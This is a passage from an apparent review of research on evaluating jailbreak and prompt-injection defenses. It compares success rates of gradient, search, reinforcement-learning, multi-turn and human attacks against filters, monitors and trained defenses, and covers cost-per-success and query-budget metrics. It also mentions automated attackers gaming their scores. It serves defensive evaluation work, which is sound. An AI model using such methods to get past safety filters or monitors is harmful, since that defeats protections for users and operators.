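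In 2026 researchers use these collections in at least three ways, and each implies a different attacker. Reš and colleagues combined AdvBench and JailbreakBench with 500 cybersecurity requests from another source and applied their 22 attacks to the combined set. Yin and colleagues reused 582 of JailbreakBench's stored prompts. Song and colleagues sent AdvBench and HarmBench requests without disguising them.

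Undisguised harmful requests are now so easy to detect that testing on them no longer separates good defenses from bad ones. Song and colleagues built versions of their detector on five different models, and every version caught at least 99% of the undisguised requests in AdvBench. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model they used for comparison, caught all of them. On a manually labeled mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the five versions classified only 70% to 75% of prompts correctly. The second test also penalizes false alarms, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but only that test leaves much room for a better defense to score higher.

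Stored jailbreaks can have the same problem, because newer models refuse many of them even without a defense. Yin and colleagues tested DoubtProbe on Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024. Without the defense, the model refused all 100 of JailbreakBench's handwritten jailbreaks, and GCG's stored prompts worked only 7% of the time, while a stored random-search attack worked 83% of the time. Xu and colleagues define a defense's success rate as (α − α_d)/α, where α is the attack success rate without the defense and α_d is the rate with it. For the handwritten jailbreaks, this is zero divided by zero. For GCG, DoubtProbe scores 100% for blocking about seven prompts per hundred. Only the random-search result, a drop from 83% to zero, provides much evidence about how well the defense works.

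The requests also limit which goals a test can cover. Most of them ask for one thing in one sentence, which suits the hobbyist better than someone with a long project. An answer that the judge scores as a successful jailbreak may also be of little use to the attacker.

### An audit with prompts from the internet

Pratap and colleagues tested whether published defenses rely on assumptions that ordinary jailbreaks violate. They gathered 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. The prompts read as normal English and use devices such as role-play and hypothetical stories. The attacker doesn't know about the defense and doesn't change the prompts. The six target models were open-weight, had 14 to 35 billion parameters, and ran on a single workstation.

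For each defense, the team wrote down what has to be true of an attack for the defense to work, and predicted what the data would look like if this were false. They say they fixed the predictions before looking at the results. Five of the defenses handle single prompts:

| Defense | What it does | What it needs the attack to be like | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 13.3% |
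| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote | Fragile, so that a few changed characters break it | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes more and more of the prompt's ending and runs a filter on what remains | Confined to a block at the end | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill them in, and votes over seven versions | Unable to survive the repair | 10.7% |
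| Semantic Smoothing | Votes over seven rewordings | Unable to survive rewording | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that a language model finds very improbable | Visibly strange | 11.5% |

GCG's gibberish has most of these properties, but a story about a fictional chemist has none of them. The perplexity filter's detector flagged no prompts in 3,000 records, and Erase-and-Check did no better when it deleted half of the prompt than when it deleted a tenth. The filter's inventors had said that it doesn't work on jailbreaks written by people, but a developer who read only the success rates against GCG could easily have missed this.

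Success rates varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defense. Nearly all of the successful attacks were against the other two, Microsoft's Phi-4 (24% success with no defense) and IBM's Granite 4.1 (56%). So against this attacker, choosing a different model would have helped more than adding any of the five defenses.

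Pratap and colleagues also argue that defenses can make a model less safe. In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defense, attacks succeeded more often with the defense than without it. The most serious case was Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, where the success rate rose from 24% to 38%. Scrambled text may interfere with a model's refusal training, but the evidence is weak. The *p*-value for Phi-4 is about 0.03, and one or two results like that would be expected by chance among 30 comparisons. Five of the 11 increases also occurred with Erase-and-Check or the perplexity filter, which as described can only block prompts, so they can't make a model more willing to answer. Those increases probably come from random variation between runs or from mistakes by the judge. The largest change in the single-prompt tests was an improvement, with Self-Denoised Smoothing cutting Granite's rate from 56% to 28%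 (*p* < 0.001).

The sixth defense monitors whole conversations and flags them when harmfulness builds up. The team spread each attack over four turns so that no single message looked bad. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 (42.1%) ended in a jailbreak, and the monitor flagged only 306 (12.1%) of those. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-turn prompt, was jailbroken 75.7% of the time. The paper that introduced the monitor had reported a 93% success rate on its own benchmark.

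The monitor missed almost nine in ten successful jailbreaks, which is a failure even after allowing for two details that make it look somewhat worse than it may be. The original paper doesn't say how to add up suspicion over several turns, so Pratap and colleagues chose a standard statistical rule themselves. They also report that the monitor wrongly flagged 15.1% of the "clean" conversations, but these appear to be attacks that the model resisted rather than chats with innocent users, and an operator might want an alarm about a failed attack.

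### What a fixed benchmark is good for

Fixed benchmarks are meant to make defenses comparable by giving every team the same prompts, so that no defense looks better because its attackers tried less hard. The comparison is fair only if the teams also set up the defense and count refusals in the same way. Yin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested SmoothLLM on the same 805 harmless instructions from AlpacaEval. Yin's team found that it led to refusals on 95% of them, while Wang's team found that at least 97% got through on GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. The teams were protecting different chatbots, but a gap this large probably comes from how they set up the defense or counted refusals.

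A stored set is also easier to run than a live attack. A team can rerun it after every change to a filter and see at once whether something has broken. A live attack needs many more queries, usually a second model to write the prompts, and somebody who knows how to run it.

The best argument is that a fixed set provides a minimum bar.

Anyone with a browser can copy a public jailbreak, including every attacker in the first table. A defense that fails on a fixed set of public jailbreaks is therefore inadequate against all of these attackers. Pratap and colleagues make this point in defense of their own method, arguing that a defense's failure against off-the-shelf prompts can't be excused by saying it was built for cleverer attackers.

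Passing a test is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. DeepSeek-R1 got a perfect score on the single-turn test, but most of the four-turn attacks succeeded against it. DoubtProbe stopped all of the stored search attacks but not all of the live ones.

Passing a test means even less when developers have tuned the defense on similar attacks. Reš and colleagues kept their training and test prompts separate, but both sets used the same 22 jailbreak methods, and the same judge model scored both. Their result shows that the defense carries over to new requests, but not whether it would work against other jailbreak methods.

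Researchers can use a benchmark's requests without its stored attacks, which keeps much of the comparability while letting attackers adapt to each defense. In their live tests, Yin and colleagues took the 100 requests from JailbreakBench as goals and let the attacking programs write new prompts for them. Nasr and colleagues did much the same in 2025 with requests from HarmBench.

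## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the defense

Nasr and colleagues attacked each of 12 published defenses with the methods they thought most likely to beat it. Only two of the defenses aim to stop jailbreaks. The other ten target prompt injection, so their results are best considered separately.

### How the attacks work

All of the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some prompts, scores how close each came to working, keeps the best ones and uses them to write the next batch. The score matters because recording only success or failure wouldn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

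The four families of attack differ mainly in who or what writes the prompts. The gradient attack is GCG, which needs white-box access. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model with no safety training writes a prompt, receives the reply and its score, and tries again, for five rounds. It gets 32 of these sessions per request, or 160 tries, and training adjusts its weights to favor prompts that scored well. The team also gave it the part of each defense's paper that explains the method. In the search attack, a program stores past attempts and has Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, write variations on them, with a limit of 800 queries. For the fourth family, the team recruited people through a contest to write the prompts.

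Automated attackers sometimes learn to raise their score without breaking the defense. One did this by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed no real weakness. The team checked the attacks by hand to exclude results like this.

### The two jailbreak defenses

RPO adds to the prompt a passage automatically tuned to block known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers is a training method that disrupts the model's activations when the model starts producing harmful output. On requests from HarmBench, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. The gradient attack, tested only against RPO, succeeded 96% of the time.

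Circuit Breakers looked much stronger in an older study that used attacks not tailored to it. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues ran six standard automated attacks against a small Llama 3 model trained with Circuit Breakers. The success rate was only 8.3%, even counting a request as broken if any of the six attacks worked. The two teams' set-ups differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap, but a developer who saw only the lower figure would have badly overestimated the defense.

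Both jailbreak results come from attackers with more access than a hobbyist has. The gradient attack needs the model's weights, and the reinforcement learning attack's score for these two defenses included the probability the model gave to harmful text, which a chat window doesn't show.

The 12 defenses also don't include a jailbreak filter. The four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested look for prompt injections. Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office messages, so a filter couldn't block them without blocking a lot of harmless text. Working instructions for a weapon are probably harder to disguise than a prompt injection, at least in the model's answer, so the failure of these filters is weak evidence that jailbreak filters would fail.

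Other experiments test jailbreak detectors directly, and the detectors do badly. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports a version of GCG tailored to HiddenDetect, a detector that reads the model's activations. The attack obtained harmful answers without detection 78% of the time on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna, though both are small models from 2023. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), two attacks that revise their prompts after each failure defeated Llama Guard 3 and SafeHarbor, a defense that looks up safety rules in a memory of risks.

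### The ten prompt injection defenses

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the ten defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles tasks such as email and travel bookings while reading text that may contain planted instructions. The table compares the benchmark's fixed attack with the search attack. The assistant is Gemini 2.5 Pro except in the last row, where the defense is a retrained Llama model.

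| Defense | What it does | Fixed attack | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the assistant's actions | 0% | 89% |
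| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | 5% | 96% |

The remaining two defenses failed against attacks that used reinforcement learning. StruQ, another training-based defense, failed every time. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while reading the suspicious text, and treats failure to repeat the key as a sign of injection. The original Data Sentinel paper reported almost no missed attacks, but the new attack got past the defense every time.

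The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so it could not show whether any defense helped. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defense, 81% with Protect AI and 47% with Spotlighting. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called fixed attacks an almost useless way to evaluate such defenses, and for this model he is right. But the drop from 75% to 47% also suggests that Spotlighting helped somewhat, which Nasr and colleagues don't acknowledge when they say that defenses of this type offer no improvement. They expect that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini as well.

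The most resistant filter was also expensive. Without a defense, Gemini completed 74% of its ordinary tasks, but with PIGuard it completed only 39%.

### The contest

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 prompt injection challenges, and together they beat every one. They could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions but didn't know whether a defense was present.

At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, while the search attack succeeded on 69%. But this compares the combined results of many people with a single run of the search attack. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack. A developer who hires one red-teamer instead of running an automated attack may therefore get a weaker test.

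The contest also shows that a defense's measured success can depend on whether testers count submissions or challenges. In one challenge with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON reduced the share of submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%. But because some submissions still succeeded, the challenge counts as a failure for MELON.

### What knowing the defense is worth

The results on MELON also directly measure how much knowing the defense helps an attacker. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker had its paper and code.

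In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, Zhou and Wang (2026) measured this in more detail for jailbreaks. They made a model begin its answer with each of its 100 most likely first tokens in turn, had it finish the answer 100 times from each one, and used a judge model to count the harmful answers. This gives each first token *v* a risk *h*(*v*) between 0 and 1. The overall risk is Σ π(*v*)*h*(*v*), where π(*v*) is the probability that the model starts with *v*.

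Their defense subtracts 32 × *h*(*v*) from the score the model gives each opening before it chooses one. Because the probabilities depend exponentially on the scores, a difference in risk of just 0.1 reduces the riskier opening's probability, relative to the safer one's, by a factor of more than 20.

Suppose one jailbreak makes the model start with an opening that always leads to a harmful response 97% of the time, and with a harmless opening 3% of the time. The risk is 0.97 without the defense, but the defense steers the model to the harmless opening and the risk falls to almost zero. With another jailbreak, every opening leads to a harmful response 80% of the time. Its risk is 0.80 with or without the defense, because no opening is safer than the others. An attacker would choose the first jailbreak unless they knew about the defense, in which case they would choose the second.

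Zhou and Wang let both kinds of attacker choose among the same nine known jailbreak methods for each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench:

| Model | Uninformed attacker, no defense | Uninformed attacker, with defense | Informed attacker, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0.44 | 0.037 | 0.044 |

On Gemma 3, attackers who knew the defense regained about three quarters of the success that the defense had taken away, but on Qwen 3.8 they gained almost no advantage because the defense could nearly always find a safe opening. Under the strongest attacks, only about 40% of Qwen's openings were more likely than not to lead to harm, compared with 93% of Gemma 3's and 88% of Gemma 4's. The Qwen result warrants caution because Qwen 3.8 was also the judge and may have scored its own answers too leniently.

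The informed attacker in this experiment has more than a description of the defense, because measuring the risks requires up to 10,000 answers per prompt and control over how each answer begins. The defense is also a research tool that nobody deploys. When Zhou and Wang used the same measurements to write new attacks on Gemma 4, the risk with the defense on was 0.397, compared with 0.396 for the best single method among the nine. Picking the best of the nine for each request had reached 0.64, so in this test the attacker gained more from choosing well among public methods than from inventing new ones.

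### One message or a conversation

An attacker can adapt simply by reading the reply and continuing the conversation, which single-message tests don't allow. Li and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers to do this in a chat window that returned only text. Up to three people tried each request, for up to 30 minutes each. They succeeded on 51.7% of requests against Circuit Breakers, and on 75.4% and 87.9% against two other trained defenses. Six automated single-message attacks combined had succeeded on 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3%, respectively.

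These defenses and the Llama 3 model they were built on are now outdated. The comparison also changes two things at once, the attacker (a person or a program) and the format (a conversation or a single message). About 92% of the successful jailbreaks used more than one message, but some of these might have worked in one. *M2S* (2025) describes ways to convert such conversations into single prompts, which are much easier to send in bulk.

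In *AutoAdv* (2025), a program attacked in both conditions, succeeding 35% of the time with one message and 86% of the time within five. But five messages also give the program five chances. Five independent single-message attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 1 − 0.65⁵ = 88% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the result doesn't show how much the conversation itself helps. *MT-JailBench* (2026) raises the same problem for this whole area of research, where a method may look better only because it had a larger search budget. *MultiBreak* (2026) makes a closer comparison by giving each approach one attempt at the same harmful aims. Conversations still did better, though a different program wrote the single messages.

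Newer figures come from Cisco, which sells AI security products. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single messages each and a total of 6,986 attacks in conversations. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
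| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Amazon's Nova models did better against conversations than against single messages. But an attacker in a conversation can send the same single message and stop, so conversations must be at least as strong an attack. This is the hardness inversion that Gilmer and colleagues warned about. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different requests and tricks. If so, the gaps for the other models don't measure the effect of extra messages alone either.

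The results show that a good score on single messages is a poor predictor of how well a model resists attacks in a conversation. GPT-5.4 looks almost immune in the first column, yet nearly a quarter of the attacks in conversations succeeded against it. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that a finished product might add, and chose prompts partly because they were known to work, so the rates don't estimate how often real users succeed.

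### What a white-box test stands for

Open-weight models face real white-box attackers. White-box tests tend to understate this threat because they usually let the attacker use the weights only to find better prompts, not to retrain the model. Li and colleagues included two white-box attacks but excluded any that modify the model. Surviving such a test is weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe to release.

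Attackers can also have a copy of the defense used by some closed products. A company may protect its closed model with an open-weight filter such as Llama Guard. An attacker who guesses which filter it is can practice on an identical copy without risking an account ban, then send the company only prompts that get past the filter.

If both the model and its safeguards are closed, hardly anyone outside the company can compute gradients, so a white-box test serves as a stress test. Li and colleagues justify their white-box test by arguing that defenses for critical uses should face stronger threats than they will meet in deployment. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) tests JBShield, a detector that raises an alarm only if the model's activations show signs of both toxic content and a jailbreak. An attacker with full access beat it by suppressing just one of the two. An outsider couldn't easily copy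 the attack, but it exposes a design flaw that a different attacker might exploit in another way. The attack's success rate doesn't predict how often outsiders would succeed.

A passed stress test is harder to interpret than a failed one, because white-box attacks aren't always the strongest. Six automated attacks, two of which had full access to the model, together broke Circuit Breakers on 8.3% of requests, while people who could see only text broke it on 51.7%.

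Testers can also tell the attacker how the defense works without giving access to its weights. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows the defense's prompts and decision rules but not its weights, and gets up to ten rounds of feedback. For a closed product, this is closer to the position of Felix, who had read only the developers' description of their filter.

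### Would anyone go to this much trouble?

An obvious objection to these experiments is that few real attackers would read the paper behind a defense, train a model to beat it and make 160 tries at each request, as the researchers did. Apruzzese and colleagues' case studies support this, and the records of misuse discussed later bear on whether it holds for chatbots. If it does, a 98% success rate applies to attackers whom most companies will rarely face. Nasr and colleagues themselves accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

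One reply is that only one person has to find an attack, and everyone else can then copy it. This is well supported for general techniques. Pratap and colleagues gathered jailbreaks from public sources, and Nasr and colleagues' search attack seems to have used only strategies already in the literature or on the internet.

The support is weaker for the finished prompts. Nasr and colleagues searched separately for each scenario or request, so their results don't establish that a prompt tailored to one would work on another. Updating a model can also make previously effective attacks obsolete, as *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) notes. Pratap and colleagues tried public jailbreaks on six models, and four refused all of them. A company that patches quickly may therefore face many copies of an attack only briefly, unless the attack is hard to patch.

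The other reply is that automation is making adaptation easier, because an attacker can now get some of the skill needed to design an attack algorithm by subscribing to an AI coding agent. The best evidence is *Claudini* (2026), in which agents such as Claude Code invented new attack algorithms with little human help. They attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety model from OpenAI. On requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agents hadn't used during development, their attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with at most 50% for more than 30 existing algorithms.

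These algorithms need white-box access, though, so they threaten open-weight models and filters far more directly than closed ones. The evidence on attackers who see only text comes mainly from prompt injection, where the search attack used a commercial model and, when it succeeded, typically needed 13 to 110 queries. These experiments don't show that criminals have adopted such tools. Developers can use them too, and *Claudini* argues that automated research of this kind should be the minimum bar for evaluating a defense.

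## Experiments that count the attacker's queries, computation and money

As the example of Nora and Felix showed, an attack success rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so a 1% chance per try becomes 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. Some researchers now report how success grows with the attacker's queries, computation or money, which applies the work factor from older security engineering to jailbreaks.

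### When some requests are harder than others

The formula assumes that every request is equally hard. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead give each request its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. After a large number of tries *N*, the share of requests that the attacker still hasn't broken is roughly

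Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N⁻ᵅ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means that many requests are nearly impossible, so the attacker's progress slows down.

One of their simulations uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, which makes the average chance of success per try about 9%. If every request had exactly that chance, 50 tries at each would break 99% of them. Because the chances vary between requests, the attacker breaks only about 74% after 100 tries and 89% after 1,000. The simple formula can therefore badly overstate how quickly an attacker succeeds across a whole list of requests, even when the average chance is right.

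Testers can save money by running fewer tries and predicting the success rate for a larger number. From 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the attack with the higher success rate after one try may not have the higher rate after many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text started with a lower success rate than another attack, ADV-LLM, but had overtaken it by the 15th try.

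Such predictions can be wrong for two reasons. First, a beta distribution gives every request a nonzero chance of success on each try, so it predicts that enough tries will succeed on every request, even if the defense would always block some of them. Second, judging errors accumulate. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, 1,000 tries will produce at least one false success on 63% of requests, even against a perfect defense.

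### The cost of one success

An attacker also pays for the tries that fail. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, which trains a model to reason about where a conversation is heading before it answers, therefore calculate a cost per successful jailbreak:

cost per success = average effort per request / attack success rate.

Suppose an attack on an undefended model takes four turns per request on average and succeeds 80% of the time. The attacker needs an average of 4/0.8 = 5 turns per success. With a defense, the attack takes nine turns per request and succeeds 15% of the time, so the attacker needs 9/0.15 = 60 turns per success, 12 times as many.

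The average number of attempts per success depends less than the success rate does on when the tester stops. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the average is 1/*p* wherever the tester sets the limit. In one of the TRACE tests, an automated attack on a defended Llama model succeeded on 11.7% of requests within three attempts and 38.3% within ten. Judged by success rate, the defense looks about three times as good with the lower limit, but the average number of attempts per success is about 25 with the lower limit and 21 with the higher one.

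Across seven multi-turn attacks, TRACE multiplied the attacker's cost per success by between 3.1 and 122. The highest figure is based on only two successes in 120 requests (1.7%), and a third success would have reduced it to about 81.

Miah and colleagues compared TRACE with six other defenses. Ranking the defenses by the attacker's effort per successful attack gives almost the same order as ranking them by success rate, and the only reversal is between two defenses that nearly tie on one attack. The orders are probably so similar because most attacks on a strong defense run until they reach the limit, so the average effort varies much less than the success rate. Effort is measured in different units for different attacks (turns, attempts or rounds of search), so the multipliers can be used to compare defenses against one attack but not to find which attack takes the least effort.

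### The same number of calls for every attack

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, compared 11 black-box attacks by giving each the same number of calls to the target model. They chose this unit because every black-box attack has to call the target and anyone can count the calls. Calls are also scarce, because companies limit them and may suspend accounts that keep sending attacks. They counted calls to the attacker's own model separately.

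Which attack succeeded more often depended on the number of calls allowed per request. With five calls on a small Llama 3.1 model, TAP, in which a language model proposes and prunes variations of a prompt, succeeded 60.5% of the time. Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the text, succeeded 43.5% of the time. With 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%, so testing at only one of these limits would have given the wrong ranking for the other.

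The order also depended on the target. The second column below averages five models from the Llama 3.1, gpt-oss and GPT-4o families, with up to 100 calls per request. The other columns allow up to 20:

| Attack | Five-model average | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM (a model rewrites the request) | 98.7% | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| CodeAttack (eight fixed templates) | 90.7% | 33% | 11% | 11% |
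| Best-of-N (random changes) | 81.3% | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| TAP (a model searches for prompts) | 70.3% | 50% | 12% | 43% |

Of the four attacks, TAP has the lowest average across the five models but is the strongest on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 20-call tests used different requests and a different judge, so their columns can't be compared with the average, but the attacks can still be compared within each column. A developer can't safely test only against the attack that was strongest on somebody else's model.

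ReNeLLM needed an average of only 3.9 calls to the target in the five-model test because it rewrites each prompt, sometimes repeatedly, before sending it. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on the attacker. It may suit someone with a graphics processor at home, who can rewrite prompts for the price of electricity but may have only one account on the service. The researchers also built their own attack from cheap existing techniques. It succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 calls, and used an average of about seven calls to each model.

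Even equal budgets don't make results comparable between papers. In this study, the prompt-rewriting attack PAIR succeeded on 79.5% of HarmBench requests against the small Llama 3.1 model. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) reports 4% for the same attack and model. The teams used different attacker models, judges, system prompts and search limits, and any of these could account for much of the gap.

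### Counting computation

Boreiko and colleagues tested which attacks do best when all of them must produce reasonably natural text. Their threat model includes a filter based on counts of adjacent tokens in a large collection of text. The estimated probability that token *b* follows token *a* is the number of times the pair *ab* occurs divided by the number of times *a* occurs, with a small correction for pairs that never occur. The filter averages these probabilities over every stretch of eight tokens and blocks the prompt if any stretch is too improbable. The threshold lets through 99.9% of ordinary text.

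They then adapted five attacks to the filter and ran them on ten open-weight models from 2024 or earlier. The filter stopped nearly all the prompts from the original versions of GCG and PRS, a random search that also uses a template. But the adapted PRS still succeeded 82% of the time on average, down from 89% without the filter, and adapted GCG fell only from 28% to 24%. PAIR, which writes fluent text anyway, stayed at 13%, so the fluent attacks still weren't the most successful, even though the filter should have favored them.

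The filter would need changes before it suited a real product. It rejected one of 300 requests in English, but 69% of the same requests in Finnish and 29% in German.

Boreiko and colleagues also measured computation in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a processor. On Llama 2, PRS succeeded 62% of the time against both their filter and one that uses the language model's own probabilities, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the second. They argue that this extra computation creates a false sense of security, because a test with limited computation could miss attacks that work.

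In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view to Boreiko and colleagues. They think a defender should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, rather than to stop every attack. This is sensible in principle, but it depends on how much the defense raises the price of an attack. If a rented processor performs 100 trillion operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the typical PRS attack costs about 43 cents per request against the simple filter and $1.95 against the other. Almost anyone who would pay the lower price would pay the higher one, so in this case Boreiko and colleagues have the better argument.

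Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of requests on which an attack succeeds against the computation spent. A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens. Each step of their version of GCG tests 128 candidate prompts and computes gradients, which takes about 131 × 2*NL* operations, plus those needed to generate an answer. With 7 billion parameters and 100 tokens, the search part of one step takes about 183 trillion operations, roughly as many as writing 50 answers of 250 tokens each.

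They ran GCG, PAIR and a set of fixed templates on ten open-weight models. These are some of the amounts of computation needed to break half of the HarmBench requests, in trillions of operations:

| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 400 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
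| The same Qwen3 with extra safety training | 189 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

GCG was 20 times as expensive against the larger Qwen2.5 model as against the smaller one, but the templates were less than three times as expensive. The increase for GCG protects the larger model very little because an attacker can use the templates instead.

Extra safety training made Qwen3 harder to break with PAIR and slightly harder with templates, but easier with GCG. Which version resisted PAIR better depended on how much computation the attacker used. The original did better at low budgets and the retrained version did better at higher ones, so a single success rate would not show the reversal.

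The amounts of computation in the table are tiny. Running 400 trillion operations takes four seconds and costs a third of a cent at the assumed rental price. The tests stopped after ten steps, whereas a standard GCG run has 500, so "not reached" doesn't show whether a full attack would succeed. The curves are useful for comparing models and attacks under the same conditions, but none of these models is expensive to break.

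### The same search on a local model and on a monitored service

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG. A full GCG run takes 256,000 queries, which is practical on a local model. Ehghaghi and colleagues' runs covered 200 requests, with up to ten steps per request and 128 candidates per step, so the total was also at most 256,000 candidates. Each run took three to ten hours on one GPU.

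Sending 256,000 prompts to a commercial chatbot would take about three days at one a second, or more than eight months at 1,000 a day. If the company's monitors flagged one prompt in 100, they would flag 2,560 in total. Without gradients, the attacker would also need a different search method, which might take even more prompts.

Computation and calls to the target are separate limits on an attacker, who may have plenty of one and very little of the other. An attacker can use computation in place of calls by finding strings on a local model and then trying them on the target. In 2023, a handful of strings that Zou and colleagues had found on open-weight models worked on nearly nine in ten requests to GPT-3.5 and about half of those to GPT-4, but on only about 2% of those to Claude 2.

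Those models are long out of date, and strings don't transfer dependably between models, so doubling the computation doesn't necessarily produce a better attack on the real target. When Ehghaghi and colleagues moved strings from a very small Qwen model to a larger one, the strings succeeded on 15% of requests, and more searching hardly helped. Zou and colleagues found that a longer search could make strings transfer worse, because they became too specialized to the local model.

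### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) attempts to estimate how much money jailbreaks cost. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization in Berkeley, tested four leading models in June and July 2026 through the companies' own interfaces, with the companies' safeguards in place.

The team began with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, and the others strengthen, disguise or follow up on an attack. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over the 23 core techniques, and had one experienced red-teamer design another 500.

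The 360 harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and the other half were blunter. The team first tested each combination on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four. It tested the remaining combinations on 24 more requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half. The team called a combination a universal jailbreak if it then succeeded on at least 75% of all 72 requests in a domain.

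| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average spending per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The difference between the models is too large to be sampling error. On Grok, about one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak, compared with more than three quarters of the expert's. The expert mostly found better ways to exploit the weak domains that the random search had exposed.

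The counts are probably too low. Three automated graders had to agree that an answer was relevant, helpful and detailed enough. In a check of 600 answers against human judgment, they wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, a technique that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and fall short of the threshold. Missed jailbreaks are unlikely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT, though. The check included 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both older models, and after a second look the human reviewers found no jailbreaks among them.

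Biology was an exception to the pattern, because the random search found no universal jailbreak there on any of the four models. It was also the only domain in which all four companies' systems blocked most undisguised requests before the model answered. This suggests that Grok's and Gemini's developers had built stronger protection for biology than for the other domains.

### How the dollar formula works

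The $58 and $278 in the table are simply the money spent on the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one, and 63 slight variations of the same trick are worth less than 63 different tricks. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend to find the first one. This imagined attacker tries combinations in random order, tests each on eight requests, and continues to 103 requests only if at least half of the eight succeed. With their default settings, the formula is

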